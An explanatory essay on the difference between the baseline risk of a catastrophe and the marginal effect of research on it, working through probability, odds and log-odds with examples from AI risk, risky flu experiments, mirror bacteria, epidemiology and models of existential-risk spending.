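# Baseline risk and the marginal effect of research on catastrophe

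## The argument and the quantities it uses

The baseline risk of a catastrophe is the probability that it happens, over a stated period, if a given piece of research or technology is absent. The marginal effect of the research is the change it causes in that probability. Anyone deciding whether to fund, permit or forbid work that bears on a rare disaster, such as a pandemic that kills millions or human extinction, needs an idea of both. Public discussion tends to focus on a single figure. For artificial intelligence, that figure is "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings about a disaster, and people compare their figures without always asking how much a given project would change them.

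Some people go further and reason from the baseline alone. If the chance of catastrophe is close to nothing, they say, then research that nudges it up or down is not worth anyone's concern. The dispute over this reasoning belongs partly to epistemology (how far can one trust an estimate of something that has never happened?) and partly to decision theory (what should one do about a very small chance of a very large loss?). In practice people have fought it out mostly over AI and over laboratory work on dangerous pathogens. In numbered form the argument runs:

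1. The baseline risk is near zero.
2. Research changes the risk only in proportion to the baseline.
3. A change that small should not affect a decision.
4. Therefore the research is irrelevant to risk.

The conclusion follows well enough from the premises. If the baseline is one in a million and research changes it by a modest fraction, the change is smaller than one in a million. If nobody should act on so small a change, the research is irrelevant to what anyone should do. "Irrelevant" has to be meant in this sense, since a tiny change is still a change. A critic therefore has to attack a premise. Premise (1) depends on whether anyone can trust an estimate near zero, and on how to interpret forecasts that differ by factors of a thousand. Premise (2) depends on whether the effect of research really does scale with the baseline. Premise (3) depends on whether a tiny change in probability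 should count. Philosophers often approach that problem through Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment about a stranger who promises a vast reward but is extremely unlikely to deliver it.

People who take AI risk seriously also disagree about how much the baseline matters. The forum post *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that once the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI exceeds 1%, AI is already the largest existential risk, and that the exact figure between 1% and 99% would change little about which projects deserve support. A commenter who works on prioritisation replied that credible figures would be worth more than billions of dollars of risk reduction, because budgets depend on them, as does the choice between racing to build a system and holding it back for safety tests. Another commenter pointed out that even the most important risk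 need not be the best one to work on: "You need to multiply by the amount of change you think you can have."

### Measuring a change in risk

Suppose the chance of some catastrophe over the next century is 2 in 1,000 without a certain research programme and 1 in 1,000 with it. The baseline risk is the chance without the programme, 0.002. The marginal effect is the change the programme makes, 0.001 − 0.002 = −0.001, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point. Across a thousand worlds like this one, the programme would prevent one catastrophe on average.

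The relative effect is the marginal effect divided by the baseline, which here is −0.001 / 0.002 = −0.5, or a cut of 50%. It is therefore true both that the programme "halves the risk" and that it "lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point", though the first sounds much larger. A person deciding how much the programme is worth needs the marginal effect, because that is the number to multiply by the harm avoided. The relative effect alone is not enough, since halving a risk of one in five lowers it by far more than halving a risk of one in a billion.

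Odds express the same information in another way. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the example, the odds fall from 0.002/0.998, which is 1 to 499, to 0.001/0.999, which is 1 to 999. The odds of a rare event are almost equal to its probability, but the two numbers diverge as the event becomes more likely. A probability of 99%, for example, means odds of 99 to 1.

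Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With natural logarithms, the example runs from −6.21 to −6.91, a shift of −0.69. The scale suits reasoning about evidence because evidence of a given strength always shifts the log-odds by the same amount. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is twice as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false doubles the odds on that hypothesis, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds whatever the starting point. Log-odds also make differences between very small probabilities easier to see. One in a thousand and one in a million both look like "about 0%", but their log-odds are −6.9 and −13.8, and moving from one to the other takes a great deal of evidence. A probability of exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity, which no finite amount of evidence can reach.

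All of these quantities are only as good as the probabilities that go into them. A casino can check the chance of a double six against thousands of throws, but nobody can check the chance of human extinction this way, because it has not happened and could happen only once. Forecasters instead give subjective probabilities, which are numbers for how strongly a person expects an event. Using numbers can reveal disagreements that words hide. The online explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* illustrates this with "I'm optimistic", which may mean a chance of doom below 1% from one speaker and below 20% from another. But nobody should read the decimal places as measurements, especially for a marginal effect, which is the difference between two subjective probabilities, one with the research and one without it. A forecaster whose estimate of the risk shifts by 1 in 1,000 from week to week will not find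 the effect in the example by subtracting one estimate from another, and does better to think directly about what the research would prevent or cause.

The word "causes" in the definition of marginal effect also excludes work that only improves the estimate of a risk. When astronomers track an asteroid and find that it will miss the Earth, estimates of the danger fall, but the asteroid was going to miss anyway. A mission that pushes an asteroid off a collision course does have a marginal effect. Tracking has one only if it leads somebody to act differently, for instance by launching such a mission in time.

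### What a baseline has to specify

A statement such as "the baseline is near zero" means little on its own. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to give a probability of catastrophe, but they say that anyone who gives one must specify the event, the deployment context, the time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number. They also distinguish three outcomes that people often confuse. Extinction means that every human being has died. Irreversible collapse means that civilisation has permanently lost the capacity for a viable future, though people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over its future, though people may live in material comfort.

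Two people can therefore seem to disagree about the baseline risk when they do not. Suppose Anna puts the risk from AI at 1 in 1,000 and Ben puts it at 1 in 10. Anna means the death of every human being by 2036, while Ben means a permanent loss of human control by 2100. Ben's event includes futures in which billions of people are alive and well fed, and his period is more than seven times as long as hers. Each may accept the other's estimate once they know which event and period it refers to.

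The same figure can describe a small or a large risk depending on the period. Most people would consider a risk of 2 in 1,000 per century small. A constant risk of 2 in 1,000 per year adds up to about 18% over a century, because the chance of getting through all hundred years is 0.998^100, or about 82%. Anyone can therefore push a baseline towards zero by narrowing the event and shortening the period. The marginal effect of research on that narrower event will usually shrink too, even though the research is just as useful.

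Estimates are also hard to compare when they assume different conditions. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several things people may mean by the term: that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that everyone dies shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can match people across most intellectual work), or that everyone dies shortly after the arrival of superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. King argues that these could have very different probabilities, and that people may disagree about one for reasons that have no bearing on another.

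In the podcast episode *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI this century at 10%. He based this on a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. His estimate of the risk therefore doubles, from 10% to 20%, if we assume that such a system is built. Neither figure is yet a baseline for a research project, because neither estimates the risk if that particular research were not done.

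That last condition, an assumption about what everyone else does, is the easiest to overlook. A forecast of what will happen already includes the precautions that the forecaster expects people to take. In the running example, a forecaster who expects the research programme to go ahead will report a risk of 1 in 1,000. A finance ministry might read the report, conclude that the risk is too small to bother with, and cancel the programme, which would raise the risk to 2 in 1,000. The ministry would have mistaken the risk with the research for the risk without it. The opposite mistake is to assume that stopping one laboratory stops the research. If a rival would do the same work six months later, the first laboratory's marginal effect is only the effect of having the work done six months earlier.

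### Research that lowers risk and research that may raise it

People apply the argument to two kinds of safety-relevant research. Some research aims to lower a risk, such as work on methods for checking whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend, or on vaccines against a strain of flu that has not yet spread. For this research, the argument is used as a reason not to fund it. Other research may raise a risk, such as building more capable AI systems or making a virus more transmissible in order to study it. For this research, the argument is used as a reason not to restrict it. The second use depends more on premise (2). Research can't remove more risk than there is, so a tiny baseline limits the possible benefit whether or not the effect is proportional. A tiny baseline doesn't by itself limit how much research can add to a risk, which could rise as far as certainty.

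The same experiment can both raise and lower the risk of a pandemic. An article in Scientific American criticises laboratory work on flu viruses that are virulent and easily passed on, citing preliminary estimates of a 0.01 to 0.1% chance of an accidental pandemic for each year that one laboratory does such work. Scientists who defend the work say it helps the world prepare for natural pandemics, for instance by guiding vaccines made in advance. The article calls this defence "highly problematic", arguing that researchers are nowhere near able to make the necessary predictions from a flu virus's genetics. So the two sides disagree about the sign of the marginal effect as well as its size. A net effect close to zero could combine a real reduction in natural pandemics with a real increase in accidental ones. The argument from a low baseline would weaken the defenders' case as much as the critics',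 because a vaccine made in advance would prevent little if the risk of a pandemic were negligible.

The estimate in Scientific American is a marginal effect, the pandemic risk that one laboratory adds in one year. If it is right, and if accidents in different laboratories are independent, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a roughly 1 to 10% chance of starting a pandemic. The estimate's lower end, 1 in 10,000, equals the figure that Ord accepted for natural pandemics in the conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, but Ord's figure was the chance of human extinction over a century. Ord doubted that experiments of this kind contribute much to the risk of extinction, since an escaped virus would be somewhat worse than its wild relatives, not thousands of times worse. Someone who shares that doubt can still think that the experiments threaten millions of lives.

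### The mirror argument

A similar argument holds that catastrophe is nearly certain, so nothing anyone does will matter. *What is "p(doom)"?* cites a complaint by the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen that people in the AI industry use the term fatalistically, as though the probability were fixed regardless of their own choices. People who believe the risk is negligible and people who believe it is overwhelming can thus both end up doing nothing.

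It is easy to slip when comparing the two ends. In the discussion under *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*, one participant wrote that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% would both make the expected value of the future ten times larger. If the future has value only when humanity escapes the catastrophe, that is true of the second cut and false of the first. The cut from 99% to 90% raises the chance of escape from 1% to 10%, which is a tenfold gain. The cut from 10% to 1% raises it from 90% to 99%, a gain of a tenth. Here are both, together with the running example:

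| Change in the risk | Marginal effect | Relative effect | Shift in log-odds | Chance of escape multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 | −0.1 percentage points | −50% | −0.69 | 1.001 |
| 10% to 1% | −9 percentage points | −90% | −2.40 | 1.1 |
| 99% to 90% | −9 percentage points | −9% | −2.40 | 10 |

The two larger cuts each lower the risk by nine percentage points, and so raise the chance of escape by nine points. They are also equal in log-odds, but their relative effects differ tenfold, because nine points is nearly all of a 10% risk and only a small part of a 99% risk. Stated exactly, premise (2) is that a given piece of research has the same relative effect whatever the baseline risk.

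## How the effect of research depends on the baseline

Premise (2) is true of some research and false of other research, depending on how the research causes or prevents the catastrophe. A safety measure might stop a fixed share of the disasters that would otherwise happen, so its effect depends heavily on the baseline. A new technology might create a new danger, in which case the baseline hardly matters.

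### Three rules for the marginal effect

Suppose first that the research opens a new route to catastrophe, independent of the existing dangers, as making a virus unlike any in nature might. Let *p* be the baseline risk and *q* the chance that the new route leads to catastrophe. Humanity escapes both the old dangers and the new one with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so the risk with the research is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), or *p* + *q* − *pq*. Subtracting the baseline leaves a marginal effect of *q*(1 − *p*). The factor 1 − *p* appears because the new route makes no difference if the old dangers would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

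Other research multiplies the existing risk *p* by some factor *k*. If a vaccine programme stops one in ten of the pandemics that would otherwise become catastrophes, *k* is 0.9. The risk with the research is *kp* and the marginal effect is *p*(*k* − 1), which is negative when *k* is below 1. Dividing by *p* gives a relative effect of *k* − 1 at every baseline, which is premise (2) as a formula.

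Research might also multiply the odds of catastrophe by *k*, which shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the baseline risk *p*. The odds go from *p*/(1 − *p*) to *kp*/(1 − *p*). The new probability is *kp*/(1 + *p*(*k* − 1)), so the marginal effect is *p*(1 − *p*)(*k* − 1)/(1 + *p*(*k* − 1)).

The table applies the three rules to research that raises a risk, with *q* at 1 in 10,000 and *k* at 1.1. That value of *q* is the lower end of the estimate in Scientific American for the chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic in one year. The entries are marginal effects in percentage points.

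| Baseline risk | New route, *q* = 1 in 10,000 | Risk multiplied by 1.1 | Odds multiplied by 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 9.9 (impossible) | 0.09 |

Only the proportional rule makes premise (2) exactly true. The odds rule makes it very nearly true at low baselines, where odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so someone arguing from a low baseline could rely on either rule. The new-route rule makes the premise false. With a baseline of 1 in a million, the research in the table raises the risk to about 101 in a million, and it would add practically the same amount if the baseline were 1 in a billion.

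The proportional rule can't hold at every baseline, though. Raising a 99% risk by a tenth would give 108.9%, which is not a probability. Research that raises a small risk by a tenth must therefore have a smaller relative effect once the baseline is high enough. The odds rule doesn't have this problem, because any positive odds correspond to a probability between zero and one.

In the second row, all three rules give the same answer to within about a tenth of one percent, because *q* happens to be a tenth of 1 in 1,000. Somebody who had measured the marginal effect exactly at a baseline of 1 in 1,000 could not tell from that one measurement which rule was correct. If she then learned that the baseline was really 1 in a million, her new estimate of the effect would differ by a factor of a thousand depending on the rule she chose.

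At a low baseline, the new-route rule hardly depends on the new danger being independent of the old ones. The dangers could be correlated, because a badly governed world could be prone to laboratory accidents and to every other kind of disaster. The new danger would then often strike worlds that would have had a catastrophe anyway. But the probability of this overlap can be no larger than *p*, so the research still adds at least *q* − *p*, provided it leaves the old dangers as they were. If *p* is 1 in a million and *q* is 1 in 10,000, the research adds at least 99 in a million.

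### The same question in epidemiology

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they apply a trial's result to patients with a different baseline risk. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example in which a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. Measured as a difference, the effect is 5 in both groups, but measured as a ratio, the outcome doubles in the first group and rises by a third in the second. Whether the treatment works differently in the two groups therefore depends on the scale used to measure the effect.

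This is called effect-measure modification, meaning that the size of an effect, on a stated scale, differs between groups. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if the treatment and the characteristic that separates the groups both cause the outcome, the effect must vary on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. So assuming that research has the same relative effect at every baseline also means assuming that its marginal effect varies with the baseline. Premise (2) needs an argument for assuming that the effect is constant on the ratio scale.

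Epidemiologists generally prefer the difference scale for making decisions. Thompson et al. (2023), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction*, quote the 2007 STROBE guidelines for reporting observational studies, which describe a consensus that absolute risks are better suited to public health and clinical decisions. *Quantifying and reducing inequity in average treatment effect estimation* says the same of the risk difference. A drug that halves the risk of a stroke prevents a hundred times as many strokes among patients with a baseline risk of 20% as among the same number of patients with a baseline risk of 0.2%.

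That still leaves the problem of predicting the difference at a baseline nobody has studied. Daniel, Farewell and Huitfeldt (2024), in *Does God toss logistic coins?*, compare the rules that statisticians commonly use to turn an untreated risk into a treated one. They show that if the baseline varies and the treatment has any effect, at most one of these rules can hold with a constant factor. The ratio rule and the odds rule give similar predictions at low risks but diverge at high ones, so a trial confined to healthy, low-risk volunteers can't distinguish between them. In one of their examples, a treatment lowers a risk of 25% to 7.7%. The same treatment would lower a risk of 75% to about 23% if the ratio is constant, or to 43% if the odds ratio is constant.

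Daniel and colleagues therefore turn to the mechanism, and two of their examples, both involving penicillin, fit this dispute well. In one, doctors give penicillin to children with a throat infection to prevent rheumatic fever. A child avoids the fever if her immune system clears the infection unaided, or if the penicillin works. If these are independent, and the penicillin is as likely to work in one group as in another, it removes the same fraction of the risk in every group, which is the proportional rule. For example, if it works for three children in four, a 4% risk of fever falls to 1%, and a 0.4% risk falls to 0.1%.

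The other example concerns anaphylactic shock, a dangerous allergic reaction, on the day treatment begins. A child goes into shock if she takes penicillin and is severely allergic to it, or if she is exposed to something else she is severely allergic to, such as peanuts. Penicillin therefore adds a cause of shock. Under the same kind of independence, the ratio of the chances of *avoiding* shock with and without the drug is constant across groups. This is the new-route rule, where *q* is the chance that a child takes the penicillin and is allergic to it. A child with no other allergies still faces the full risk *q*.

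Based on such cases, earlier work by Huitfeldt and colleagues recommended using the ratio of risks when a treatment protects and the ratio of the chances of escaping the outcome when it harms, for a wide but not unlimited range of treatments. The two examples assume an independence that is open to doubt. Frail children may be both less able to clear an infection and less likely to benefit from penicillin, and a child allergic to penicillin may well have other allergies. Daniel and colleagues show that such links bend the straight lines into curves, but the lines don't move where the baseline risk is zero. A child with no baseline risk of fever still gains nothing from the drug, and a child with no baseline risk of shock still acquires some risk from it.

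The odds rule has less support. Daniel and colleagues derive it from a causal model of this type, but only by linking the causes in a way that depends on the size of the treatment effect. They doubt that anyone could know this in advance, though they allow that a more complicated mechanism might lead to the odds rule more naturally.

Epidemiologists can test their choice of rule by repeating the trial on sicker patients, but nobody can compare worlds where the baseline risk of extinction is high with worlds where it is low. For catastrophes, the case for any of the three rules therefore has to rest almost entirely on an account of how the research would affect the risk.

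### Lowering a risk and raising one

If the penicillin examples are representative, research that lowers a risk will often satisfy premise (2), at least roughly, and research that raises one often will not. Whatever the mechanism, research can lower the probability of catastrophe by at most *p* but can raise it by as much as 1 − *p*. When *p* is 1 in a million, even a perfect safety programme would prevent only one catastrophe in a million worlds, while a careless experiment could cause a hundred, or a hundred thousand.

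A near-zero baseline is therefore a reason to doubt the value of a safety programme, though it may not be a sufficient one. It is not a reason to dismiss a danger that the research itself would create. Someone who says "pandemics like this almost never happen, so this experiment can't matter much" is relying on a baseline that leaves out the risk the experiment would add.

A better version of the reply is that the reasons for thinking *p* small may also be reasons for thinking *q* small. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if something sets it off and nothing then stops it. Say the chance of a severe natural pandemic this century is 10%, one laboratory adds another 1%, and 1 in 1,000 severe pandemics would end in human extinction. The baseline risk of extinction from pandemics is then 1 in 10,000, and the laboratory adds 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the baseline. If humanity is much hardier, and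 only 1 in a million severe pandemics would end in extinction, the baseline falls to 1 in 10 million and the laboratory's contribution to 1 in 100 million, which is still a tenth. Premise (2) holds because the same defences protect against both natural and laboratory pandemics.

But the baseline could be low because natural pandemics are rare. If the chance of a severe one this century were 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 of them led to extinction, the baseline would be 1 in a million, and the laboratory would still add 1 in 100,000, ten times the baseline. So one has to know why the baseline is low, and whether that reason would still hold once the research had been done. Toby Ord doubts that an escaped laboratory virus would be thousands of times worse than its wild relatives. This is the right sort of reason because it concerns what happens after an escape, but it applies only to extinction.

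The same test applies to AI. Someone might think catastrophe unlikely because no machine could ever overpower a civilisation of billions of people. That reason, if it is sound, covers future systems as well as present ones. But if their reason is that nobody has yet built a machine capable of it, that is no reassurance about a project to build one.

Research can also lower and raise risk at the same time. Daniel and colleagues discuss vaccination against COVID-19 in 2021, when some people whose vaccine had not worked might have felt protected and mixed more with others. Under their model, vaccination can lower the risk of going to hospital in groups where that risk was high and raise it in groups where it was very low, because people in little danger gain little from the vaccine and can be harmed by the extra mixing. They suggest that protective clothing in sport might have a similar effect.

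Experiments on dangerous viruses can have this structure too. Suppose a research programme prevents a tenth of natural catastrophes but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe by a new route. The two effects cancel at a baseline of about 1 in 1,000. If the baseline is 10%, the programme lowers the risk by almost one percentage point. If the baseline is 1 in a million, it raises the risk about a hundredfold. A lower baseline makes this programme look worse because it shrinks the benefit and barely changes the harm. The argument from a near-zero baseline therefore weakens the defenders and the critics of such experiments equally, as it appeared to earlier, only if the harm, like the benefit, is proportional to the baseline. If an accident would be a new route, the argument supports the critics.

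### A baseline of zero

Mirror bacteria are the clearest example, because they do not exist. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" molecules and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, as a left glove reverses a right one. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) that such organisms could cause widespread and irreversible harm to people, animals and plants. They also explained that mirror life cannot arise from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. If nobody makes a mirror bacterium, the chance of a catastrophe caused by one is zero.

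At a baseline of zero, the relative effect of research is undefined, because computing it means dividing by zero. Under the proportional rule, multiplying zero by any factor gives zero, so no amount of research could produce a dangerous new organism. Under the new-route rule, the marginal effect is *q*, the chance that the research leads to a disaster. This case is enough to refute premise (2), at least as a general claim about research.

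Adamala and colleagues do not estimate *q*. They call their analysis uncertain and ask other scientists to challenge it. They also report that most of them were sceptical at first, and the group includes researchers who had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They judge that the ability to create these bacteria is probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. They find little to weigh against the risk, because other methods could supply the foreseeable benefits. They recommend that, unless compelling evidence of safety appears, nobody create mirror organisms, the rules not permit research with that aim, and funders say they will not pay for it. An article in Think Global Health describes a later joint statement by researchers, funders and policymakers that takes a similar position, and argues that scientists' self-restraint now has to become lasting policy.

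The baseline is zero only if the event is defined narrowly, as a catastrophe caused by mirror bacteria. If the event is a catastrophe from any source this century, the baseline includes risks such as nuclear war and natural pandemics, and the relative effect of creating mirror bacteria is finite. Suppose *q* were 1 in 1,000. With a baseline of 1 in 100, the marginal effect would be 0.099 percentage points, a relative increase of about 10%. With a baseline of 1 in 10, it would be 0.09 percentage points, a relative increase of about 1%. Defining the event more broadly therefore reduces the relative effect but barely changes the added probability of catastrophe.

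Defensive work on the same organisms has a different baseline. Adamala and colleagues suggest that scientists might study how to detect mirror bacteria and limit the damage they could do, without building any, in case efforts to prevent their creation fail. This work prevents harm only if somebody makes such a bacterium, so its value depends on the chance of that happening. That chance is not zero merely because no mirror bacteria exist today, so a funder would be wrong to judge defensive work by the zero baseline that applies to creating them.

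### Scoring actions in log-odds

People who think catastrophe is very likely have a different problem with premise (2). If humanity's chance of survival is 1 in 10,000, a project that doubles it still leaves catastrophe almost certain, so the work can seem pointless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who holds roughly this view of the risk, proposed half-jokingly that people measure their progress in the log-odds of human survival. Doubling the odds then counts as one bit of progress, or 0.69 in natural logarithms, however low the odds were before.

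Some readers who rejected his pessimism liked the log-odds scale. One of them imagined an optimist who puts the risk from AI at 20% and a pessimist who puts it at 99%, both watching researchers make a breakthrough that both had considered crucial. The optimist's figure might fall to 10% and the pessimist's to 98%. The optimist's drop is ten times as large in percentage points and about fifty times as large in relative terms, but in log-odds the two drops are nearly equal (−0.81 and −0.70). The scale is attractive because it separates how much the breakthrough helps from how hard the problem was in the first place, while a percentage combines them. People who will never agree about the difficulty may therefore still agree about the value of the breakthrough.

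A combination lock illustrates the same separation. Two people are trying to open a lock without knowing how many dials it has. Each dial has ten digits, and they learn that the first digit is 3. If there are three dials, the chance that a single guess is correct rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If there are ten, it rises from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion. Both people can agree that the clue makes a correct guess ten times as likely, a gain of about 3.3 bits, even if they disagree about the number of dials. But the clue adds nearly a percentage point to the chance of success with three dials and almost nothing with ten.

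The lock behaves in this way because of how locks work. For AI safety, one supporter of the scale offered the following model. Humanity survives if the quality of its safety research exceeds some threshold. The quality is uncertain and has a logistic distribution, which looks much like the familiar bell curve with somewhat fatter tails. Let *m* be its centre, *s* a measure of its spread and *T* the threshold. The chance that quality exceeds the threshold is 1/(1 + e^(−(*m* − *T*)/*s*)), and the log-odds of that chance are (*m* − *T*)/*s*. A project that raises the centre by an amount *d* therefore adds *d*/*s* to the log-odds of survival. The threshold has dropped out. An optimist with a low threshold in mind and a pessimist with a high one should give the project the same score, as long as they agree on *d* and *s*. (Someone who is unsure where the threshold lies has to average over several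 baselines, and the result may not be logistic at all.)

This depends heavily on the logistic distribution. If we use a normal distribution instead and raise its centre by a tenth of a standard deviation, the log-odds of success rise by about 0.16 if the chance of success was 50%, and by about 0.49 if it was 1 in a million. The two distributions are hard to tell apart in the middle, where evidence is easiest to get, but they differ at the extremes, where optimists and pessimists place the chance of success.

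The true curve may not be smooth. If safety research is useless until it reaches a definite standard, the chance of survival stays flat as the research improves, jumps when it reaches the standard, and stays flat afterwards. In that case, only the project that brings the research up to the standard changes the chance of survival.

The curve may also be flat because research doesn't decide the outcome. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe is certain in 98% of possible futures, whatever researchers do, and has a 50% chance in the other 2%. They would put the total risk at 99%. A project that halves the odds of catastrophe wherever research matters would reduce the risk in those futures from 50% to 33%, and the total to about 98.7%. The log-odds fall by 0.29 for this person, compared with 0.69 for someone who thinks research matters in every future. The two can therefore score the project differently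 even if they agree entirely about how good it is. Log-odds remove disagreement about the baseline that comes from putting the threshold in different places, but these two disagree about how often research matters.

Even where log-odds measure progress well, they are a poor guide to choices. A coin toss that leads to a 0.1% chance of survival on heads and a 1% chance on tails gives a 0.55% chance overall, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should prefer it to a fixed 0.5% chance. But theaverage log-odds of the toss correspond to a chance of about 0.32%, so someone who maximised average log-odds would turn it down. By the same reasoning, they might refuse to learn important facts, because learning them would spread out their estimates. Yudkowsky's answer was that log-odds are a short-term target and probability is the long-term one. A gambler who expects many more bets does well to think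 in fractions of his bankroll, even if he ultimately wants money. That seems right for someone with a long series of small gains ahead, but it doesn't help a funder making a single choice between two grants.

Measuring risk in log-odds doesn't show that safety work matters when the baseline is near zero. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that the scale "stretches out" probabilities near zero and one. Cutting a risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million therefore changes the log-odds by the same amount as cutting one from 50% to 33%, but the second cut prevents more than 300,000 times as many catastrophes.

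## What the other dangers do to the value of reducing one

The value of reducing one risk depends on how likely humanity is to survive the others. Deflecting an asteroid does little for a civilisation that is about to destroy itself in some other way. Two people can therefore agree on how much a project would lower the risk from asteroids, or from AI, and still disagree about whether it is worth much.

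### Dividing a budget among several disasters

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, consider someone who must divide a budget among several independent disasters, any one of which would end humanity. Humanity's overall chance of survival is therefore the product of its chances of surviving each disaster. Let *s* be the chance of surviving a given disaster with no new spending, which is one minus the baseline risk. Let *a* be the disaster's "addressability", the amount that chance would rise if the whole budget went to it. If the gain is proportional to the money, spending a small share *x* of the budget on the disaster multiplies humanity's overall chance by 1 + *xa*/*s*. The money should therefore go first to the disaster with the highest ratio of *a* to *s*. That ratio can be high because spending reduces the risk a lot or because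 humanity is unlikely to survive the disaster without it.

The second reason can outweigh a large difference in the first. In an example from Elga and colleagues, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, which gives a 1.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the 4% to 9% lifts the overall chance to 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% adds forty percentage points instead of five, but lifts the overall chance only to 3.2%. Suppose either project would use the whole budget, but the money can be split between them. Their formula then gives 60% of it to the first catastrophe and 40% to the second. This raises the separate chances to 7% and 56%, and the overall chance to 3.92%, which is higher than either project achieves alone.

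When every risk is small, this effect almost disappears. Suppose the chances of surviving two disasters are 99% and 99.9%. A project that adds 0.05 percentage points to either chance raises the overall chance of survival by almost exactly 0.05 points, and the gain differs by less than 1% depending on which chance the project raises. Someone who thinks all the risks are low can therefore rank projects by their marginal effects on individual risks, without multiplying by the chances of surviving the other disasters, at least over a single period.

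Elga and colleagues also tested whether people follow the rule. They recruited Americans online and asked them to divide an imaginary $100 million among three disasters to minimise the chance that any of them would happen. Participants saw each disaster's probability and how far the full budget would reduce it. Each person solved 6 problems from a set of 120. The analysis of the first experiment covers the 783 people who finished and passed a check question.

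These participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. They rightly gave more to disasters that were cheap to reduce, but took too little account of how likely humanity was to survive each one. To measure this, Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula with one weight for baseline survival and another for addressability. The best allocations had weights of 3.63 and 2.98. The participants' weights were 0.97 and 2.39, about a quarter and four fifths of what they should have been.

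People did no better when the ratio was easier to work out. In a second experiment, 797 people saw the same problems described as chances of avoiding each disaster, and another 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers whole spending plans, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, so that they don't have to compare projects one at a time.

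The three groups included 2,072 of the roughly 3,600 people recruited. Among those given the multiplying factors, 59% failed the check question, compared with about a third of the others, so that condition may have tested arithmetic as much as judgement. The experiments are good evidence that people handle large risks badly when the risks multiply, but the participants were not policymakers. The problems used survival chances drawn at random from between 1% and 99%, so the results provide no evidence about how people treat a risk of one in a million.

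### What surviving a century is worth

A civilisation that survives this century's dangers has to face the next century's. The philosopher David Thorstad therefore argues, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), that believing the risk to be high usually weakens the case for reducing it. He starts from a simple model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and extinction ends all value. An earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), credits this model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

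If each century we survive is worth *v* and the risk of catastrophe per century is *r*, the expected value of this century is *v*(1 − *r*), that of the next is *v*(1 − *r*)², and so on, which adds up to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is worth 4 centuries like ours if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

If humanity survives this century, it gets the century itself, worth *v*, and the future beyond it, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. A project that cuts this century's risk by an absolute amount *d* is therefore worth *dv*/*r*. A project that cuts the risk by a fraction *f* lowers it by *fr*, so it is worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, regardless of *r*. For example, halving a risk of 20% and halving a risk of 0.1% are both worth half the value of a century.

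| Risk in every century | Value of surviving this one | Cutting this century's risk by a tenth | Cutting it by 0.01 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.0005*v* |
| 2% | 50*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.005*v* |
| 0.1% | 1,000*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

The last column shows why a low baseline makes a given absolute cut worth more. The same cut is worth 200 times as much at 0.1% as at 20%, because the people it saves can expect a future 200 times as long. In a blog post about the paper, Thorstad says that many people in this debate may have been making their opponents' case. People who want more spending on extinction risks tend to stress how high the risks are, while those who want less stress how low they are.

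Even if premise (2) is true and the research has the same relative effect at every baseline, the model gives it the same value at every baseline. This seems to count against people who dismiss safety research because the baseline is near zero, but they usually have one danger in mind, whereas *r* in the model is the risk from all dangers together. Let *b* be the part of *r* that comes from that one danger. Cutting *b* by a fraction *f* lowers the total risk by *fb*, which is worth *fv* × *b*/*r*, so the value of the cut depends on the danger's share of the total risk.

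Suppose the risk from one danger is 1 in a million per century. If the total risk from all dangers is 20% per century, halving that one danger this century is worth 2.5 millionths of a century, or about two hours of human existence. If that danger is the only one humanity faces, halving it this century is worth fifty years. The argument from a near-zero baseline is therefore strongest for a small danger among large ones, and much weaker for someone who thinks humanity is safe overall and will stay safe.

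Research that creates a new danger does more expected harm when the total risk is low, so people who believe that civilisation is very secure should expect the greatest loss from it. Adding a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction this century removes about eighteen days of expected human existence if the total risk is 20% per century, and ten years if it is 0.1%.

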